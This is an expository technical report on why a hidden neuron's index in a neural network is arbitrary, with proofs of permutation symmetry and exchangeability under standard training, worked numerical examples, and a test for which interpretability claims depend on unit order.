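# Why a hidden neuron's index is arbitrary, and how to test claims that its position carries function

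## Hidden units can be reordered without changing the network

An artificial neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness values of a photograph into a score for each kind of object that could appear in it. What the function does depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by making small corrections over many examples. The network computes in stages called layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and each consists of hidden units, often called neurons.

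A computer keeps the units of a layer in some order, so each unit has a number, called its index, from 1 up to the width of the layer. Researchers who study individual units use the index as a name. In an ordinary network, there is little reason to expect units with nearby indices to do related work, the way nearby cells do in parts of the brain. Reordering the units of a layer leaves the network computing exactly what it did before, provided each unit keeps all its weights. This follows from algebra alone. Ordinary training also favours no place in the order, but showing that requires a separate argument.

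### One hidden layer

A hidden unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds its own constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function, the nonlinearity, to the total. The next layer multiplies the result by further weights and adds it to the other units' weighted outputs. "Hidden unit" therefore means one coordinate of a hidden layer together with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Two nonlinearities recur in this report. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Tanh (hyperbolic tangent) squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1.

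With one input number x, one output number and n hidden units, the whole network is a sum:

f(x) = a₁s(w₁x + b₁) + a₂s(w₂x + b₂) + … + aₙs(wₙx + bₙ)

Here s is the nonlinearity, and unit j has incoming weight wⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weight aⱼ. Many networks also add a constant to the output, which doesn't matter here.

The index j in this formula only shows which three numbers belong to the same unit. Each unit contributes one term to a sum, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so reordering the triples (wⱼ, bⱼ, aⱼ) leaves f(x) unchanged for every x. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on feedforward networks, give the example of two units. If all the weights into and out of them are swapped, each unit computes what the other used to, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers. Reed and Marks add that one could equally well swap the two indices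 and leave the weights where they are.

Relabelling a layer means reordering its hidden units and moving all of each unit's weights with it. This leaves the network's function unchanged, a property called the layer's permutation symmetry. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a functional symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves the output the same for every setting of the weights and every possible input. Permutation symmetry meets this definition, so it holds before and after training, including on inputs outside the training data.

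### A worked example

An example network has three hidden ReLU units with incoming weights w = (1, −1, 2), biases b = (0, 1, −1) and outgoing weights a = (3, 2, −1). For the input x = 2, unit 1 computes 1 × 2 + 0 = 2, unit 2 computes −1 × 2 + 1 = −1, and unit 3 computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. ReLU changes the −1 to 0 and leaves the other two values unchanged. The network multiplies these values by the outgoing weights and adds them, so its output is 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 − 1 × 3 = 3.

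| Arrangement | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | −1 × 3 = −3 | 3 |
| Units 1 and 3 swapped whole | −1 × 3 = −3 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 |
| Only their incoming weights and biases swapped | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 0 = 0 | −1 × 2 = −2 | 7 |

In the last row, the outgoing weights did not move with their units. The value 3 is now multiplied by the outgoing weight 3, and the value 2 by −1, so the output rises to 7 and the network is no longer a relabelling of the old one.

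Some inputs do not reveal the faulty swap. When x is zero or negative, units 1 and 3 both output zero, so swapping their outgoing weights has no effect and the broken network agrees with the original. The two networks also agree at x = 1, where both output 2. A test of a relabelling should therefore compare outputs over many varied inputs and allow for tiny differences in the last digits, because rounding depends on the order of addition.

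### The same argument with matrices

Real layers have many inputs and many outputs, and matrices keep the bookkeeping short. Let W be the matrix of incoming weights, with one row for each hidden unit, let b be the list of biases, and let A be the matrix of outgoing weights, with one column for each hidden unit. Then

f(x) = A s(Wx + b)

where s acts on each entry separately. Unit j is row j of W, entry j of b and column j of A.

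A permutation matrix P contains a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list by P changes the order of its entries and nothing else. For the swap in the example, the rows of P are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Its transpose Pᵀ, the matrix with rows and columns exchanged, puts the entries back, so PᵀP = I, the identity matrix, which leaves every list as it was. To relabel the layer, replace W by PW, b by Pb and A by APᵀ. The first two operations reorder the rows of W and the entries of b, and the third reorders the columns of A in the same way. The new network computes

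APᵀ s(PWx + Pb) = APᵀ s(P(Wx + b)) = APᵀP s(Wx + b) = A s(Wx + b)

which is the old one. The only step that needs a reason is the second equality, where P moves from inside the nonlinearity to outside it. Suppose P puts the entry that used to stand at position k into position i. Reorder first and apply s afterwards, and position i holds s(zₖ). Apply s first and reorder afterwards, and position i again holds s(zₖ). The two operations commute because s treats each entry by itself and treats all of them alike.

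Both conditions matter. If half the units of a layer used tanh and the other half ReLU, only swaps within each half would be sure to leave the network's output unchanged. Lau and Su (2026) point out in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* that P cannot in general be a rotation. For example, a quarter turn takes (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and ReLU then gives (0, 1), but applying ReLU before the quarter turn gives (−1, 1). Zhao and colleagues show that this restriction disappears in a purely linear two-layer network, where any invertible matrix can replace P if its inverse replaces Pᵀ. With an elementwise nonlinearity, the individual units therefore matter because they can't be freely mixed into new combinations, but their order is still arbitrary.

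A deeper network repeats the argument at every hidden layer. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the general form. With a separate permutation matrix Pₗ for each layer l, the new weights and biases are

Wₗ′ = Pₗ Wₗ Pₗ₋₁ᵀ and bₗ′ = Pₗ bₗ

so each weight matrix has its rows in the new order of its own layer and its columns in the new order of the layer before. The rows of one matrix and the columns of the next must follow the same permutation. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, note that using different ones generally changes the network's behaviour, which is what happened in the last row of the table.

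P is the identity at the network's input and output because positions there have meanings set outside the network. For example, the first input may be the top left pixel, and the third output may be the score for "cat". The positions of hidden units have no such outside meaning, so Zhou and colleagues describe the units as having "no inherent order". In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, they treat each channel as a unit. The channels can be reordered, but the positions inside a filter can't, because they correspond to places in the image.

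Reordering units in real weights requires knowing whether the software stores a unit's incoming weights as a row or a column. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes the input as a row on the left of the weight matrix, so a unit's incoming weights form a column and its outgoing weights form a row. The mathematics is the same with rows and columns exchanged.

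### Gated layers

Many current language models use a more elaborate hidden layer, the gated MLP (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a network of this plain layered kind). The models in Meta's Llama family are an example. Each hidden unit computes two sums from the same input, puts one of them through a nonlinearity to form a gate, and multiplies the gate by the other sum. In matrix form, without biases,

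f(x) = W_down( s(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. In SwiGLU, the version in Llama, s is a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU. Unit j now consists of row j of the gate matrix, row j of the up matrix and column j of the down matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) writes out what a single unit adds to the output: the gate value times the up value, times the unit's outgoing weights. The layer's output is again a sum of such terms, one for each unit, and again the order of the terms makes no difference.

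Lau and Su prove the matrix version. Replace W_gate by PW_gate, W_up by PW_up and W_down by W_down Pᵀ. The gate values and the up values both arrive in the new order, so their entrywise product is the old product in the new order:

s(PW_gate x) ⊙ (PW_up x) = P( s(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

The Pᵀ in the down matrix then cancels the P. Any gate and up biases move with their rows. The result also holds for the other common gated layers (GLU, GeGLU and ReGLU), which differ only in s.

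Reordering the units in a gated layer requires moving each unit's gate row, up row and outgoing weights together. Suppose two units have gate values 2 and 0 and up values 5 and 7, and both have an outgoing weight of 1. The output is 2 × 5 + 0 × 7 = 10. Swapping only the gate rows changes it to 0 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 14. Someone who follows the procedure for a plain layer, which has only one incoming matrix, will make this mistake.

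Some methods, such as a search for "knowledge neurons" that hold a particular fact, produce a list of top-ranking hidden-unit indices. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) observes that, because of this symmetry, the list depends on how the units are numbered. The listed units may be real, but their numbers refer to one particular copy of the weights.

### How many orderings there are

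A layer of n units has n! orderings, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Three units have 6 orderings, and ten have about 3.6 million. Each feed-forward layer in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden units, which have about 10^9381 orderings. Each layer can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply across layers, and twelve layers of that width have about 10^112,576 orderings.

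Each ordering of the hidden units gives a different setting of the weights, unless two units have identical weights, and all of these settings compute the same function. A weight file lists the units in one of these orders. That order isn't necessarily random just because there are many possible orders, since a new deck of 52 cards comes sorted even though it could be arranged in a vast number of ways.

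### Is anything else left open?

Robert Hecht-Nielsen drew attention in a 1990 paper to the fact that hidden units can trade places without changing the function a network computes. A year later, *On the geometry of feedforward neural network weight spaces* (Chen and Hecht-Nielsen, 1991) introduced this property with the words "as is well known". Hecht-Nielsen also raised the harder converse question of whether two networks that compute the same function must be relabellings of each other.

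For tanh networks there is one further freedom to allow for. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one can reverse the sign of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and the two changes of sign cancel. Héctor Sussmann showed in 1992 that for a network with one hidden layer of tanh units, reorderings and sign flips are the only possibilities, provided the network is irreducible. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, sets out the exact condition. A network is reducible if it meets any of these descriptions:

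- some unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so it contributes nothing;
- some unit has an incoming weight of zero, so it contributes only a constant;
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias, so one unit could do the work of both;
- two units have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other, which comes to the same thing because tanh is odd.

Otherwise, the network is irreducible. Sussmann also showed that a network is reducible exactly when a smaller network could compute the same function. Weights chosen at random would give a reducible network with probability zero. Training does not choose weights at random, however, so Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible networks may matter in practice. The equivalent weight settings of an irreducible network are isolated points, whereas a path of equivalent settings joins any two of them in a reducible network, because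 a spare unit can serve as temporary storage. One unit's weights can move gradually into the spare unit, the second unit's weights into the first unit's place, and the first unit's weights from the spare unit into the second's old place. This swaps the two units' indices without changing the function at any point.

Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the uniqueness result to tanh networks of any depth, under conditions that nearly all weight settings satisfy. An observer who could try every input and see every output could in principle work out the number of layers and units and every weight, apart from the signs and the order of the units. To show this, they let the input take complex values and studied the points at which the output blows up. In the first hidden layer these points form evenly spaced rows, one for each unit, and a row's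 spacing and offset determine that unit's weight and bias, up to sign. Points belonging to deeper layers accumulate around those of the layers before, which also reveals the number of layers.

The theorem implies that, for these networks, the function determines the collection of hidden units and their weights, up to sign, but not which unit is number 1. Later work extended such uniqueness results to more networks. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) studied a broader family of nonlinearities in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, and Zhao and colleagues list results for recurrent and several other networks.

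Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, showed how these symmetries divide the space of all weight settings into wedge-shaped regions. The regions are copies of one another, and each contains a version of every function the network can compute. With sign flips included, a layer of n tanh units has 2ⁿ × n! equivalent settings, which Reed and Marks put at 3.7 billion for ten units. Equivalent settings all lie on one sphere around the origin, because reordering the weights and reversing their signs doesn't change the sum of their squares. In principle, a training procedure could search only one region, but Reed and Marks doubt that this helps much, because one region is still enormous and a method that improves the weights step by step works equally well in any region.

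A sorting rule can pick out a single region. Farrugia-Roberts describes a procedure, published by Rüger and Ossen in 1997, that flips signs until every bias is positive and then orders the units by bias. Unit 1 then has the smallest bias in the layer, so its index means something, but only because someone chose that rule.

### Other freedoms in the weights

Reordering is one of several ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. For ReLU units, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. Unit 1 of the worked example could have an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.3, and the network's output would stay the same. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* shows that in a gated layer, one can multiply a unit's up row by any nonzero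 number and divide its down column by the same number, leaving the gate unchanged. Using −1 reverses the sign of the unit's value, so whether a gated unit is "positive" or "negative" on some input is also a matter of convention. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), plain layers with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use, allow only reordering.

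ReLU networks can have further redundancies, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call hidden symmetries in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. The simplest case is a unit that no input switches on, because small changes to its weights have no effect. Another arises when two units in consecutive layers are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect. In experiments on randomly initialised networks, Grigsby and colleagues estimated that the chance of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as networks get deeper and rises towards one as the layers and the input get wider. A ReLU network's function therefore does not always determine its individual units as it does in Sussmann's theorem, but the units can always be reordered without changing the function.

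### A result about functions

The order of units in a trained network can be informative even though changing it doesn't affect what the network computes. After Rüger and Ossen's procedure sorts a network's units by bias, anyone who knows a unit's index knows something about its bias. The network still has the full permutation symmetry, so shuffling its units would leave every output unchanged. A training procedure that treated low-numbered units differently from high-numbered ones could also leave a pattern in the order without breaking the symmetry.

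A change of weights that preserves a network's function can still change how the network trains. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows this for the rescaling of gated units. Training adjusts weights according to gradients, which measure how the network's error responds to a small change in each weight. Multiplying a unit's up row by c and dividing its down column by c divides the up row's gradient by c and multiplies the down column's gradient by c. The original and rescaled networks start with identical outputs, but ordinary gradient training can make them diverge. Whether relabelled networks also train differently depends on how the training procedure handles the units, which can't be determined from the algebra in this section.

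## Why training does not put the units in a meaningful order

Sorting a trained network's units, as Rüger and Ossen's procedure does, makes their indices informative without affecting the permutation symmetry. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) sort the units of each layer by the weight each unit gives its first input. This rule puts the incoming weights of the three-unit example network in the order −1, 1, 2.

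The symmetry alone therefore can't show that an index carries no information. That conclusion follows if we also assume that the initial weights favour no index and that training treats all indices alike.

### The two premises

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines both premises precisely. Let θ⁰ be a network's initial weights and π a relabelling of its hidden units. Let A be the training procedure, a function that turns initial weights into final weights. A includes the training data, their order and every other choice made during training, so only the initial weights are random.

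- **Invariant initialisation:** for every relabelling π, the relabelled weights π(θ⁰) have the same probability distribution as θ⁰.
- **Permutation-equivariant training:** for every relabelling π and all initial weights, A(π(θ⁰)) = π(A(θ⁰)). Relabelling before training gives the same result as relabelling afterwards.

Invariant initialisation means that a set of initial weights and the same set with its units relabelled were equally likely to come up, even though relabelling can change the particular weights. The units are therefore exchangeable before training starts.

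Standard initialisation meets this condition. The software draws all of a layer's incoming weights independently from one distribution, and all its outgoing weights independently from another. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (Chijiwa, 2023) gives a common scheme for a network with d inputs and N hidden units, in which incoming weights are drawn uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, and outgoing weights uniformly between −1/√N and 1/√N. These ranges depend on the widths of the layers but not on a unit's index. Because the draws are independent, the probability density of the whole set of weights is a product with one factor for each weight. Reordering the hidden units changes only the order of the factors, so the density stays the same.

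Drawing the initial weights independently is sufficient to make a unit's index arbitrary, but it isn't necessary. *Beyond IID weights* (2023), where IID means independent and identically distributed, studies sparse and low-rank networks whose initial weights can depend on one another, but whose joint distribution stays the same when the rows or columns of a weight matrix are reordered. For example, a scheme might choose half the units at random and set their weights to zero. The units would then be dependent, because finding one at zero makes the others slightly less likely to be zero, but every index would be equally likely to be chosen.

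### Why gradients follow the units

Whether ordinary training is permutation-equivariant depends on the gradients. In the network with one input and one output, unit j contributes aⱼs(wⱼx + bⱼ) to the output f(x). Let E be the error on a training example and let g be the rate at which E changes with f(x). Write s′ for the slope of the nonlinearity, which for ReLU is 1 at positive inputs and 0 at negative ones. The chain rule of calculus gives three gradients for unit j:

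- for the incoming weight wⱼ: g × aⱼ × s′(wⱼx + bⱼ) × x
- for the bias bⱼ: g × aⱼ × s′(wⱼx + bⱼ)
- for the outgoing weight aⱼ: g × s(wⱼx + bⱼ)

Each formula contains the unit's own three numbers together with x and g, which all units share. The other units affect g only through the network's output, and relabelling the units doesn't change that output. A unit therefore receives the same gradients whatever its index.

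In the example network, the input x = 2 gives the output 3. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the error is half the squared difference, so g = 3 − 1 = 2. Plain gradient descent subtracts from each weight its gradient times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step does the following.

| Index | Weights (w, b, a) | Gradients | Weights after the step |
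|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 3) | (12, 6, 4) | (0.88, −0.06, 2.96) |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 2) |
| 3 | (2, −1, −1) | (−4, −2, 6) | (2.04, −0.98, −1.06) |

The step lowers the output from 3 to about 1.75. Swapping units 1 and 3 before the step leaves the output at 3 and g at 2. The unit with weights (2, −1, −1) is now at index 1, but it has the same gradients, (−4, −2, 6), and ends at the same weights, (2.04, −0.98, −1.06). Swapping the units after the step instead would have produced the same network.

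A short general argument covers every architecture with the symmetry. Let θ be the list of all the weights, and let P be the permutation matrix that carries out a relabelling on this list. The symmetry means that E(Pθ) = E(θ) for every θ. Taking the gradient of both sides gives

Pᵀ ∇E(Pθ) = ∇E(θ)

where ∇E is the list of gradients. Multiplying by P, and using PPᵀ = I, gives

∇E(Pθ) = P ∇E(θ)

so the gradients of the relabelled network are the old gradients in the new order. Laurent and colleagues reach the same result by following the gradient calculation backwards through the layers. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) derives it separately for feed-forward and convolutional layers, and Zhu and colleagues state it for the gated MLP.

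Rescaled copies of a network, by contrast, can drift apart in training. Replacing P with a diagonal matrix D in the same calculation gives ∇E(Dθ) = D⁻¹∇E(θ), whereas matching steps would require D∇E(θ). Permuted copies avoid this mismatch because the transpose of a permutation matrix is its inverse.

### Why the usual optimisers keep the copies matched

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is an optimiser, a rule that turns gradients into weight changes. At each step, it computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and subtracts the learning rate times that gradient from the weights. Laurent and colleagues prove by induction that SGD is permutation-equivariant, which means that two networks that start as relabelled copies of each other remain so throughout training if both runs use the same batches in the same order. The networks match at step 0 by assumption. If they still match after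 k steps, their gradients are relabelled copies too, so subtracting these with the same learning rate keeps the networks matched after step k + 1.

Momentum, a common addition to SGD, replaces the current gradient with a running average of past gradients. This average starts at zero for every weight, so reordering the hidden units at the start of training reorders the averages in the same way as the gradients. Adam, which is widely used for language models, also tracks the average squared gradient of each weight and takes smaller steps where this is large. Each weight's step size therefore depends on its own gradient history, which moves with the unit when the units are reordered. Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018), in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, call such rules "index commuting" and give SGD, Adam and RMSprop, a relative of Adam, as examples.

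Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, also require a stopping rule that gives the same answer for relabelled networks. Stopping when the error on held-out data no longer falls meets this requirement, because the error depends only on the network's function. Some training procedures would not treat relabelled networks alike. Zhu and colleagues mention learning rates that depend on a unit's index as an example, and Laurent and colleagues suspect that VeLO, an optimiser that is itself a trained network, is another.

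### The proof that trained units are exchangeable

With both premises in place, the proof takes four steps.

1. The trained weights are θ = A(θ⁰). Choose any relabelling π without looking at the weights.
2. Relabelling the trained network gives π(θ) = π(A(θ⁰)).
3. Because training is permutation-equivariant, this equals A(π(θ⁰)), the result of training from relabelled initial weights.
4. Because initialisation is invariant, π(θ⁰) has the same distribution as θ⁰. Applying the same function A to two random quantities with the same distribution gives two results with the same distribution. So A(π(θ⁰)) has the same distribution as A(θ⁰), which is θ.

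Hence π(θ) and θ have the same distribution for every relabelling π; that is, the trained units are exchangeable. For any initial weights from which training produces a curve detector at index 5, swapping units 5 and 900 gives an equally probable start from which training produces the same detector at index 900.

The proof does not apply to the sorted network because sorting is not permutation-equivariant. If sorting counts as the last stage of training, relabelling the initial weights no longer relabels the final network. The example network ends with incoming weights −1, 1, 2 whatever order its units started in. Sorting uses a relabelling that depends on the weights, which step 1 does not allow.

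Tsuchida and colleagues gave a version of the proof in 2018. They followed the joint distribution of the weights through one update and then repeated the argument, so their result holds after every step of training and a typical order cannot gradually emerge. They also showed that in a weight matrix between two hidden layers, both the rows and the columns are exchangeable. In the first matrix, only the rows are exchangeable, because the columns correspond to the network's inputs. In the last matrix, only the columns are, because the rows correspond to its outputs.

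*Exchangeability in Neural Network and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (2025) proves the theorem for any group of parameters that can be reordered without changing the function. Piven and colleagues extend it to collections of networks from several training recipes, showing that the units are exchangeable across the mixture if they are exchangeable under each recipe.

### What exchangeability implies about position

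Exchangeability implies that a quantity such as a unit's bias has the same marginal distribution, meaning its distribution ignoring all other quantities, at every index in a layer. Over many training runs, the bias of unit 1 takes small, large and negative values as often as the bias of unit 2,000 does. Laurent and colleagues derive this for the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of a network's weights given the training data, and write that "all the layer-wise marginal distributions are identical". In Tsuchida and colleagues' result, the symmetry applies only to hidden units. The weights that different hidden units give to the top left pixel of an image have the same distribution, but the weights for the top left pixel may be distributed differently from those for the centre pixel.

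Laurent and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden units on a simple classification task, collected 10,000 sets of weights, and plotted the outgoing weight of one unit against that of the other. The main cluster of points appeared twice, the second time with the two units swapped. For a larger network trained on a dataset about energy efficiency, they compared the weight distributions of two units with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two distributions, and found no significant difference. This result is consistent with equal marginal distributions but doesn't prove that they are equal, because the tests could miss a small difference.

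Exchangeability is a stronger condition than equal marginals. Suppose a researcher scores each unit for selectivity, meaning how strongly it prefers one kind of input, based on its behaviour and not its index. If ties are broken at random, every ranking of the units is equally likely. With three units, each of the six possible rankings has probability 1/6. In a layer of 3,072 units, the most selective unit has probability 1/3,072 of being at any given index.

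Neighbouring units have the same expected similarity as units far apart, whatever the measure of similarity. A relabelling can keep unit 1 in place and exchange units 2 and 3,000, so units 1 and 2 have the same joint distribution as units 1 and 3,000. A layer may well contain similar units, but they have no tendency to be adjacent. Suppose a layer of 3,072 units contains 1,000 pairs of near-duplicates. Two given units are neighbours with probability 2/3,072, so on average only about 0.65 of the 1,000 pairs will be adjacent.

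These statements all follow from one description of the trained layer. Laurent and colleagues split a trained network into its sorted version and the permutation that restores the actual order. They show that every permutation is equally likely, regardless of the sorted version or the training data. A trained layer is therefore statistically the same as a sorted layer shuffled uniformly at random. The data and the task influence which units the layer contains, but not their order.

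### Units can be exchangeable without being independent or alike

Exchangeable units can still depend strongly on one another. Units are independent if knowing the weights of some gives no information about the weights of the rest. Training removes this independence because the shared factor g in every gradient depends on all the units. Once a few units have reduced the error on some kind of input, g is smaller for those inputs, so they change the other units' weights less. Tsuchida and colleagues therefore treat trained weights as exchangeable but not IID.

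They use a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which describes the dependence that exchangeability allows in an infinite sequence. The sequence Q₁, Q₂, … is exchangeable exactly when one could produce it as Qᵢ = f(A, Bᵢ), where A is a random number drawn once for the whole sequence, each Bᵢ is drawn independently, and f is a fixed function. (This A is unrelated to the training procedure above.) All the dependence between terms comes from the shared value A.

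A real layer is finite, and its units can depend on one another in ways that this formula doesn't cover. The positions in a shuffled deck of cards, for example, are exchangeable, but finding the ace of spades in first place rules it out everywhere else. A layer in which exactly one unit detects a certain word would behave the same way.

Exchangeable units also don't have to resemble each other. Suppose training a two-unit layer always produces one unit that detects vertical edges and one that detects horizontal edges, with both arrangements equally likely. Each unit has a probability of one half of detecting vertical edges, so their marginal distributions are the same. But in every trained network the two units do different jobs, and knowing one unit's job reveals the other's.

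The differences between units come from the random initial weights. If all the units started with the same weights, the formulas above would give them identical gradients, and they would stay identical throughout training. Slightly different starting weights allow the units to specialise. They also determine which index ends up with which function, without regard to the unit's position.

Units can have equal marginal distributions without being exchangeable. Suppose a coin toss determines whether units 1 and 2 of a four-unit layer detect vertical edges and units 3 and 4 horizontal ones, or the reverse. Each unit has an even chance of detecting vertical edges. But units 1 and 2 always detect the same orientation, and units 1 and 3 never do, so the layer has positional organisation. A comparison of single units across many runs, such as Laurent and colleagues' Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, would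 miss it.

### A fixed seed gives one particular order

Computers produce random numbers from a starting number called the seed. If the seed, software and hardware are the same and the calculations repeat exactly, training produces the same network every time, with the same unit at index 17. One might therefore object that the order of the units is not random.

The probabilities in the theorem describe the draw of the initial weights, and a fixed seed selects one result of that draw. Writing down the order of a shuffled deck makes the order repeatable, but it doesn't make neighbouring cards related. Similarly, "unit 17" identifies a unit in one weight file, but the unit's function can't be inferred from its number. Zhu and colleagues adopt this view when they treat only the initial weights as random and count two models with different seeds as independent, even if both learned from the same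 data.

The theorem requires the initial weights to be independent of everything in the training procedure A, including the order of the batches. Often a single seed generates both, and the theorem then relies on the random number generator to produce streams that behave as if they were unrelated, which good generators are built to do.

Patterns can also appear by chance in a single ordering of the units, or in a small set of orderings. Piven and colleagues note that a finite collection of networks need not be symmetric even when the distribution they are drawn from is. For example, among 100 independently trained networks with 3,072 units in a layer, the chance is about 80% that at least two have their most selective unit at the same index. If a pattern recurred across many different seeds more often than chance would explain, that would be evidence against one of the premises.

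### Dropout breaks the match in a single run

Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step to keep the network from relying on any one of them. The list of units to switch off, called a mask, identifies them by index. In the example network at x = 2, the three units contribute 6, 0 and −3 to the output, so a mask that switches off index 1 leaves an output of −3. If units 1 and 3 are swapped first, the same mask removes a different unit and leaves an output of 6. The gradients then differ too, and the two runs diverge. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues classify training with a fixed list of masks as not permutation-equivariant.

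The conclusion survives if the masks count as random too. Write A(θ⁰, M) for training from initial weights θ⁰ with masks M. Relabelling the weights and the masks together relabels the outcome:

π(A(θ⁰, M)) = A(π(θ⁰), π(M))

Ordinary dropout switches off each unit independently with the same probability, so the relabelled masks π(M) are as likely as M. If the masks are also independent of the initial weights, the pair (π(θ⁰), π(M)) has the same distribution as (θ⁰, M), so the trained units are still exchangeable. Zhu and colleagues call this property equivariance in distribution and extend their theorem to cover it. They add that language model developers typically no longer use dropout.

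The same reasoning applies to other randomness in training. Laurent and colleagues handle random batch order by comparing the two runs under the same order, then averaging over all orders. This works because batch order does not depend on the units' indices. Dropout requires relabeling the masks before averaging.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Relabelling a layer's units changes the order in which the next layer adds their contributions. Two training runs that start from the same weights, except that the units are relabelled in one, can therefore differ in their last digits after a single step, and thousands of further steps can magnify the difference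 until the networks no longer match.

Permutation-equivariance, and thus the theorem, holds only approximately on a real machine. Rounding can make two runs differ, but it would produce positional organisation only if it pushed units at particular indices towards particular functions consistently across many seeds. In a network with one hidden layer, an error in the final sum changes the output and hence g, which enters every unit's gradient in the same way, regardless of where that unit's contribution came in the sum. Rounding errors can grow and lead a run to a different solution, but they give no reason for similar units to end up at neighbouring indices.

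This argument makes an effect of rounding unlikely but does not rule it out. Software often processes the units of a layer in blocks, and if the arithmetic differed from block to block, a very coarse number format might leave small differences between the blocks. Laurent and colleagues set aside strongly quantised weights, which can take only a few values, for a related reason. Two units may then have identical weights, so fewer than n! of the orderings are distinct. Such ties do not affect exchangeability, since swapping two identical units changes nothing.

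## Which claims about neurons depend on their order

The arbitrary order of units in a trained layer undermines only some claims about them. A claim depends on that order if rearranging the units, each moved with all its weights, could change the claim from true to false. Such a claim needs separate evidence that the stored order is organised. Permutation symmetry is no objection to the other claims.

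### The relabelling check

The three-unit example network has outgoing weights of 3, 2 and −1. The claim "exactly one unit has a negative outgoing weight" is true in all six orderings of the units. The claim "the outgoing weights decrease with index" is true in the original ordering, but swapping units 1 and 3 makes it false. The network computes the same function after the swap, so the decreasing pattern plays no part in how it works.

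A claim that mentions a unit's index may need a new index after the units are relabelled. Suppose unit 1,203 of a layer responds to French, and a relabelling moves it to index 88. In the relabelled copy, "unit 1,203 responds to French" may be false, because a different unit now has that index, but "unit 88 responds to French" is true. The index is only a name for the unit. Its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights identify it just as well, and the unit with those weights responds to French at any index.

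Let C(θ, S) be a claim about the units with indices S in a network with weights θ. For a relabelling π, let π(θ) be the relabelled weights and π(S) the new indices of the same units. The claim passes the check if, for every π, C(π(θ), π(S)) is true exactly when C(θ, S) is true.

The claim "Units 1,200 to 1,240 form a language region because they are adjacent" fails the check, because a relabelling can scatter these 41 units across the layer and they will respond to language exactly as before. The narrower claim that these 41 units respond to language passes, and may be an interesting discovery.

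In general, a claim passes if it uses indices only as names, but is likely to fail if it uses them as numbers, with words such as "next to", "between" or "early".

| Claim | What happens after relabelling | Depends on order? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1,203 responds to French | The unit responds to French at its new index | No |
| These 40 units form a module | The same 40 units still work together | No |
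| Switching off these 40 units lowers accuracy on French | Switching off the same units has the same effect | No |
| One unit in ten responds to French | The count stays the same | No |
| Layer 20 has more French units than layer 3 | Every unit stays in its layer | No |
| Units 1,200 to 1,240 form a language region because they are adjacent | The units scatter but respond as before | Yes |
| Early indices handle syntax | Syntax units can move to late indices | Yes |
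| Neighbouring units respond alike | Units get new neighbours | Yes |

A claim that depends on neuron order can still be true, for example if someone sorted the neurons or trained the model to give them a spatial layout. But after ordinary training every ordering is equally likely, so such a claim needs a statistical test.

A claim that passes the relabelling test can still be false, or depend on another arbitrary choice, such as the scale of each unit. At x = 2, the example network's units have activations (outputs after the nonlinearity) of 2, 0 and 3, so the unit with weights (2, −1, −1) is the most active under any labelling. But rescaling the first unit by a factor of 10 raises its activation from 2 to 20, making it the most active, without changing the network's function.

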